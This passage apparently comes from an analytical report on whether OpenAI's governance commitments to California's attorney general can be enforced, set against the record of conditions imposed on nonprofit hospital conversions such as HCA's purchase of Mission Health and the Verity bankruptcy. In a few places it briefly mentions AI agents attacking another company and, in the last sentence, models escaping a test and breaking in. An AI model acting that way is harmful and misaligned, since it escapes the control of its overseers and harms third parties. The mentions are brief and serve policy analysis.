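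Teri Olle, who directs the California branch, said the unresolved issues would be "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors". The argument was shrewd because investors dislike uncertainty before a listing. That gives an attorney general bargaining power even if he would eventually lose in court, where a judge may be reluctant to take shares from people who bought them in good faith.

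Bonta could grant the second request without OpenAI's consent. He could ask about conflicts at the meetings under paragraph 18, or use a subpoena. But he cannot rewrite the MOU alone. To get an independent monitor or more nonprofit-only directors, he would have to persuade OpenAI to agree, or prove a breach of charity law serious enough for a judge to order those changes.

He does not appear to have reopened the deal. His November lawsuit may still give the coalition some of what it wanted, since OpenAI has a strong reason to settle before it goes public, and a settlement could include changes to its governance. But the suit's claims concern safety and deception, so a settlement could easily leave out the coalition's concerns about overlapping boards and the nonprofit's assets.

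### Enforcement by elected officials

No one can compel an attorney general to enforce the commitments. Courts leave the decision to sue to the official's judgment, and neither agreement requires an investigation of a suspected breach.

An attorney general's limited staff also has many other matters to handle. The November complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and the company they are suing can hire almost any law firm it wants. The MOU requires the nonprofit to reimburse the state for reviewing certain transactions, but not for this lawsuit. California law allows the attorney general to recover legal fees in a charity enforcement case, which is one practical reason to add a charity claim.

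Attorneys general have more political incentive to enforce some conditions than others. Voters can understand an attack by AI agents on another company, or harm to a teenager. An attorney general who sued because the PBC had applied too lenient a test of its directors' independence would get less credit, even if that breach did more long-term damage to the arrangement. OpenAI is also a major California employer, and the MOU records how much the state values its jobs and taxes. Bonta's willingness to sue anyway is evidence that such considerations do not always prevent enforcement.

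Both offices were on the ballot in November 2026, with new terms beginning in January 2027. Bonta sued 13 days after the vote, so the suit itself could not have won votes in that election. He had entered into the MOU as attorney general on behalf of the people of California, and it passes to whoever holds the office next. A successor who disliked it could achieve much the same effect as canceling it by ignoring an overdue report or an evasive briefing. If OpenAI goes public in the first half of 2027 as expected, the officials serving those new terms will decide whether to challenge any changes it makes to the nonprofit's control.

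## How similar conditions held after earlier nonprofit conversions

OpenAI's commitments are a year old, and no attorney general has gone to court over them. Conditions on nonprofit hospital takeovers have a much longer record. When a for-profit company takes over a nonprofit hospital, the state's attorney general often approves the deal in return for promises about what the company will do afterward. In California, buyers could expect such conditions to last five to ten years, according to *Surviving the AG Conversion Process* (2014), a guide for hospitals by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A buyer would typically have to keep providing emergency care, give a minimum amount of charity care and send the attorney general a compliance report every year.

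### Mission Health's ten-year promise

In 2019 HCA Healthcare, a for-profit hospital chain, bought Mission Health, a nonprofit system in western North Carolina, for $1.5 billion. State law let Attorney General Josh Stein check that the price was fair and that charitable assets would stay in charitable use, and he was satisfied on both points. But he feared that HCA would cut services to raise profits, so he made further promises a condition of not objecting, according to the North Carolina Attorney General's *Complaint* (2023).

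HCA agreed not to discontinue listed services at Mission Hospital in Asheville, including emergency care and cancer treatment, for ten years. It could end one early only if an advisory board consented in writing, or if events beyond HCA's control made the service impossible or commercially unreasonable. HCA appoints half of that board, and Dogwood Health Trust, a foundation that received the proceeds of the sale, appoints the other half. Dogwood also hires an independent monitor and has the first right to enforce the promises. If Dogwood hasn't fixed a breach within 40 days of hearing from the attorney general, he can sue in Dogwood's name.

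Stein did so in December 2023. He alleged that HCA had cut staffed beds for cancer inpatients from 44 to 24, that the hospital's cancer center no longer employed any medical oncologists, and that emergency staff were treating patients in the waiting room. HCA denied any breach. A working draft from Wake Forest University (2024) concluded that Mission's board had apparently not expected HCA to cut patient-care staff so aggressively to save money.

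### An argument over "discontinue"

Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, argues that HCA must provide the listed services at or above the level Mission provided before the sale. HCA says it breaks the promise only if it eliminates a service completely. The North Carolina Business Court found both readings reasonable in its July 2026 *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* and left the question for trial.

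Mission's own oncologists saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. But Judge Julianna Earp could not rule that HCA had "discontinued" first chemotherapy treatments, because some patients could apparently still get them elsewhere in the hospital.

The attorney general's office had noticed the problem before the sale closed. One of its lawyers, Jennifer Harrod, wrote to colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels. She added, "That's not what the APA [asset purchase agreement] says." Stein's office negotiated other changes. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care* credits the office with extending HCA's commitments to Mission's facilities around the region from 2024 to 2029. But the court found that Stein's review left the clause on Mission Hospital's services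 unchanged.

HCA then used Harrod's email as a defense, arguing that Stein had known what the clause meant, had let HCA go ahead on that understanding, and could not now claim that it meant something else. Lawyers call this equitable estoppel, and courts rarely allow it against a government using its public powers. Earp declined to decide the case on this ground because nobody had shown that Harrod's view reached HCA. But she agreed with HCA that the defense would not interfere with a governmental power, because the attorney general's right to enforce the agreement came from the contract.

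The North Carolina ruling matters for OpenAI, although it does not bind a California judge. If Bonta's staff emailed one another in 2025 about what the MOU failed to secure, OpenAI could ask for those emails in a lawsuit over the MOU. It would have more trouble using them against a claim that the nonprofit's directors breached their duty to the charity, because the attorney general's power to bring that claim does not come from the MOU.

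The two agreements also share some of the same kinds of wording.

| HCA's promise | What the parties dispute | Comparable words in OpenAI's MOU |
|---|---|---|
| It "shall not discontinue" listed services | Whether a sharp reduction is a breach | OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to protect teens |
| Trauma care "generally consistent with" the existing program | How many lapses this allows | SSC approval right "consistent with current practice" |
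| "Oncology services" | Whether this includes complex blood cancers | "Safety and security issues" |
| "Provision" of services | Whether supplying a building, staff and equipment is enough | SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases |

The promise on trauma care is easier to apply than the others because it refers to a program with published standards. The American College of Surgeons allows at most two patients per nurse in intensive care. HCA's former chief nursing officer at Mission testified that the hospital exceeded that ratio less than four times a month, and Earp noted that even this could be found too often at trial. A dispute over the SSC's "current practice" would have no comparable number for measuring compliance.

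Earp did settle the meaning of "provision". HCA argued that it only had to supply what doctors needed and could let them decide whether to treat anyone. She ruled that it had to make the services available to patients. An attorney general could argue by analogy that the SSC does not "have" a power if it lacks the staff and information to use it. The analogy is loose, but it would be a better argument than any based on the word "continue".

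### What the monitor added

HCA's strongest evidence in 2023 came from the independent monitor's findings. HCA's lawyers wrote that the monitor had confirmed the company's compliance "every single year since 2019", Healthcare Dive reported. Stein sued anyway, relying on evidence from doctors, nurses and ambulance crews.

More recent monitoring has been less favorable to HCA. In July 2026 the current monitor, Affiliated Monitors, reported two instances of potential noncompliance during 2025, according to WFDD's *Judge allows NC attorney general’s lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026). One involved the end of industrial rehabilitation services at a Mission facility and reduced access to some other services. The other concerned a federal finding that patients at Mission Hospital were in "immediate jeopardy", the most serious finding a hospital can receive. Federal inspectors had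 made four such findings there in five years, according to a statement by Jackson quoted in Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson’s Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*.

A monitor could not have told Bonta what "safety and security" means in OpenAI's MOU. A favorable report on such a vague promise could even have helped OpenAI in court, as HCA hoped its own monitor's reports would help it.

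Who the monitor works for also matters. Carolina Public Press reported that Gerald Coyne of Affiliated Monitors called Dogwood's role "a little unusual" because in many states the health department or the attorney general enforces such conditions directly. Dogwood is at least separate from the company it monitors, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit shares most of its directors with the PBC.

More than two and a half years after Stein sued, the court had not set a trial date, and the ten-year promise runs out in January 2029. In October HCA also challenged the state's authority to enforce the agreement, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026). OpenAI would find it harder to make that challenge, because Bonta is a party to the MOU.

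Buncombe County, whose ambulance service says it has borne some of the costs, tried and failed to join the attorney general's suit against HCA. According to WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024), a win for the attorney general could change HCA's future conduct but would not compensate the county for the past.

### Verity's conditions in bankruptcy court

In 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved a restructuring of the six-hospital Daughters of Charity chain that involved funds managed by the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital. The chain became Verity. State law required her written consent, so she was in a stronger position than Bonta, who would have had to sue to stop OpenAI in 2025.

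Harris set 21 conditions for O'Connor Hospital in San Jose and 22 for St. Louise Regional Hospital in Gilroy. Both had to offer acute and emergency care for ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge rejects attorney general's attempt to block sale of 2 California hospitals*. They also had to maintain specified levels of intensive care, cardiac care and other services. The conditions were written to bind "any and all current and future owners".

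Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018, less than three years later, when it was losing $175 million a year. Santa Clara County agreed to buy the two hospitals for $235 million, but it could back out unless the court removed the conditions. Verity's bankers had contacted more than 170 potential buyers, and nobody else bid.

The office of Harris's successor, Xavier Becerra, told the court in writing that he "does not object to the sale". At the hearing five days later, it said that he did object and that the filing had been "inartfully drafted". In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018), Judge Ernest Robles ruled that Becerra had given up his right to object.

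Robles also ruled that Becerra would have lost anyway. Bankruptcy law lets a judge sell property free of someone else's interest in it when other law permits, and Robles counted the conditions as such an interest. He found no California statute that let Becerra enforce them against the county, which had never agreed to them. He reasoned that the legislature had wanted to protect charitable hospitals from for-profit buyers, and that a county already has a legal duty to care for the poor. He held that the conditions were "enforceable only to the extent that they are supported by California law", regardless of their wording about future owners.

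KFF Health News' *California Attorney General And Santa Clara County Face Off Over Sale* reported that Becerra asked for a pause while he appealed, but Robles refused because he thought a delay would probably reduce the care available to the public. The sale closed on March 1, 2019. Becerra's loss may not have hurt patients, since county officials had warned that his position could force the hospitals to close.

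That reasoning depended partly on the buyer being a county, but Robles later also ruled against Becerra in a sale to a private buyer. In August 2020 he approved the sale of another Verity hospital, St. Francis Medical Center, to Prime Healthcare for more than $350 million. Becerra had set 21 conditions, and Verity objected to three of them as too burdensome, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Repertoire's *Verity gets green light to sell 384-bed hospital to Prime Healthcare* (2020) reported that these three concerned charity care and community benefits. The court also approved a negotiated agreement resolving Verity's emergency motion over the additional conditions.

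OpenAI seems unlikely to go bankrupt, but a company that borrows heavily can fail quickly if investors lose confidence. If the PBC went bankrupt, the MOU might protect the public even less than Verity's conditions did. Bonta could still enforce the MOU against the nonprofit, but the PBC owns the business, and a buyer of its models would not have signed it. The bankruptcy code requires nonprofits to follow state charity law when they sell property, but the PBC is for-profit. A judge could also approve a sale that the nonprofit opposed. Because creditors are paid before stockholders, the nonprofit could lose its Class N stock along with the rest of its stake.

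Verity's case is more reassuring about what happens when an attorney general leaves office. Becerra fought for conditions that Harris had negotiated, and Jackson has continued Stein's lawsuit. But both successors belonged to their predecessors' party, so neither case shows what a successor from the other party would have done.

### Steward and the end of a five-year promise

In October 2010, Massachusetts Attorney General Martha Coakley approved the sale of Caritas Christi, a nonprofit chain of six Catholic hospitals, to Steward Health Care, an affiliate of the private equity firm Cerberus. The state's highest court and health department also had to approve the deal, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Coakley gives approval to Caritas deal* (2010). No judge reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization.

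Steward agreed not to transfer the hospitals for three years. Coakley's office also negotiated to extend the ban on closing them from three years to five, though the extension applied only under certain conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *AG Coakley Restructures Deal with Steward as Part of Office's Review* lists further terms, including no cuts to inpatient psychiatric and detoxification beds and $1.5 million for five years of monitoring by the attorney general and the health department. Critics had wanted a five-to-seven-year ban on resale, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Conditions include a three-year ban on closing any hospitals*.

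The state did monitor Steward during those years. The Massachusetts attorney general's office published compliance reports in January 2013 (*Interim Reports on Steward Health Care System*, 2013) and December 2015. Steward had promised to cooperate fully with the attorney general's inquiries, but in 2014 it failed to give other state regulators its audited financial statements. They began fining it $1,000 a week, which a hospital chain could easily afford to ignore, and the total had reached $12,000 when a hospital blog covered the dispute in *Enforcing AG agreements with hospital* (2014).

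The five-year terms ended around the close of 2015. Steward went bankrupt in 2024 and that summer closed Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six. The ban on closures had ended more than eight years before, so the closure does not show that Steward broke its 2010 promises.

OpenAI's MOU is stronger than Steward's agreement in this respect because it has no expiry date, which is unusual for such agreements. In November 2026, for example, Minnesota's attorney general set a ten-year term when he let Sutter Health combine with Allina Health (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Sutter Health, Allina Health enter into 10-year oversight agreement*, 2026). OpenAI also has less to gain by delaying a lawsuit, since it could not wait for the MOU to run out. The nonprofit could still end the MOU's most important terms by giving up the Class N stock.

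### Money and licenses as security

In 2021 Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, approved a change in the ownership of Prospect Medical Holdings, which had two hospitals in the state, on condition that $80 million went into escrow. The money was to cover the hospitals' operating expenses and improvements for five years, according to The Public's Radio's *Prospect Medical ownership change wins approval with $80M in escrow*. Neronha also hired his own monitor, the accounting and consulting firm RSM.

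Prospect still fell behind on its bills. In November 2023 it told Rhode Island Attorney General Neronha that more than $24 million of them were over 90 days old. Neronha went to court under a state law that allows him to seek "immediate relief" to enforce any condition of approval. He later approved the sale of both hospitals to a nonprofit foundation, with 40 new conditions. The escrow gave Neronha security that he did not first have to win in court, but it did not ensure that Prospect paid its bills on time.

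Under Washington State law (*RCW 70.45.100*), the state's health department can audit a converted hospital at the buyer's expense and, after a hearing, suspend or revoke the hospital's license.

Bonta has neither kind of security against OpenAI, because the company needs no similar license to train or release a model and the MOU sets no money aside. He could have asked for a block of PBC shares that would pass to the nonprofit if the PBC broke certain promises. This would have worked better for the precisely defined commitments, such as publishing an annual report, than for those that depend on judgment.

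### How often companies keep such promises

No one appears to have counted how often buyers keep these conditions or how often attorneys general enforce them. The closest study is a 1997 report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* examined 14 hospital conversions and found that most of the agreements included promises to continue charity care and services, and that the boards of the new for-profit hospitals and joint ventures were responsible for checking whether their own hospitals complied.

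OpenAI's arrangement is similar in that the PBC's board decides whether its own directors are independent. Attorneys general have since become more involved in policing hospital deals, so the GAO's findings are a poor guide to how well conditions hold now.

The hospital cases don't provide a failure rate either, though they are better evidence of how conditions fail. They are easy to find because they ended in lawsuits or bankruptcy, while a hospital that kept its emergency department open for ten years would rarely make the news.

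### Where hospitals are a poor comparison

Many people can see when a hospital cuts back. Stein could build his case on accounts from nurses who had counted their patients and paramedics who had waited outside with an ambulance. Federal inspectors also visited the hospital, independently of his case. But few people outside OpenAI can tell whether the SSC reviewed a model properly, and employees who can tell may fear losing their jobs if they speak up.

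Another difference is that hospital buyers mostly promised results, such as a working cancer ward, whereas OpenAI mostly promised that certain people would make certain decisions. An empty board seat is easier to prove than a "discontinued" hospital service. But OpenAI could fill every seat on time and make bad decisions about safety without breaking those promises.

OpenAI's conditions may hold better than the hospitals' did because most of them cost less to meet. Emergency departments are expensive to staff, and Verity was already losing money when it asked for relief from its conditions. OpenAI can keep most of its governance promises for almost nothing. The exception is the SSC's power to halt a release. One halt could cost the company billions, and OpenAI will be most tempted to weaken that power when it is short of money.

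After a hospital sale, the charity usually has money but no control over the hospital. Dogwood, for example, cannot replace HCA's directors. OpenAI's nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors, and if its board used that power, it could correct the company in days, without the years of litigation North Carolina has needed.

Court orders are also less useful against some of the harms OpenAI could cause. A judge can order HCA to hire oncologists and reopen beds, which will help future patients even if it does not help past ones. An order against OpenAI could improve its next test, but it could not undo a break-in by models that had escaped from an earlier one.
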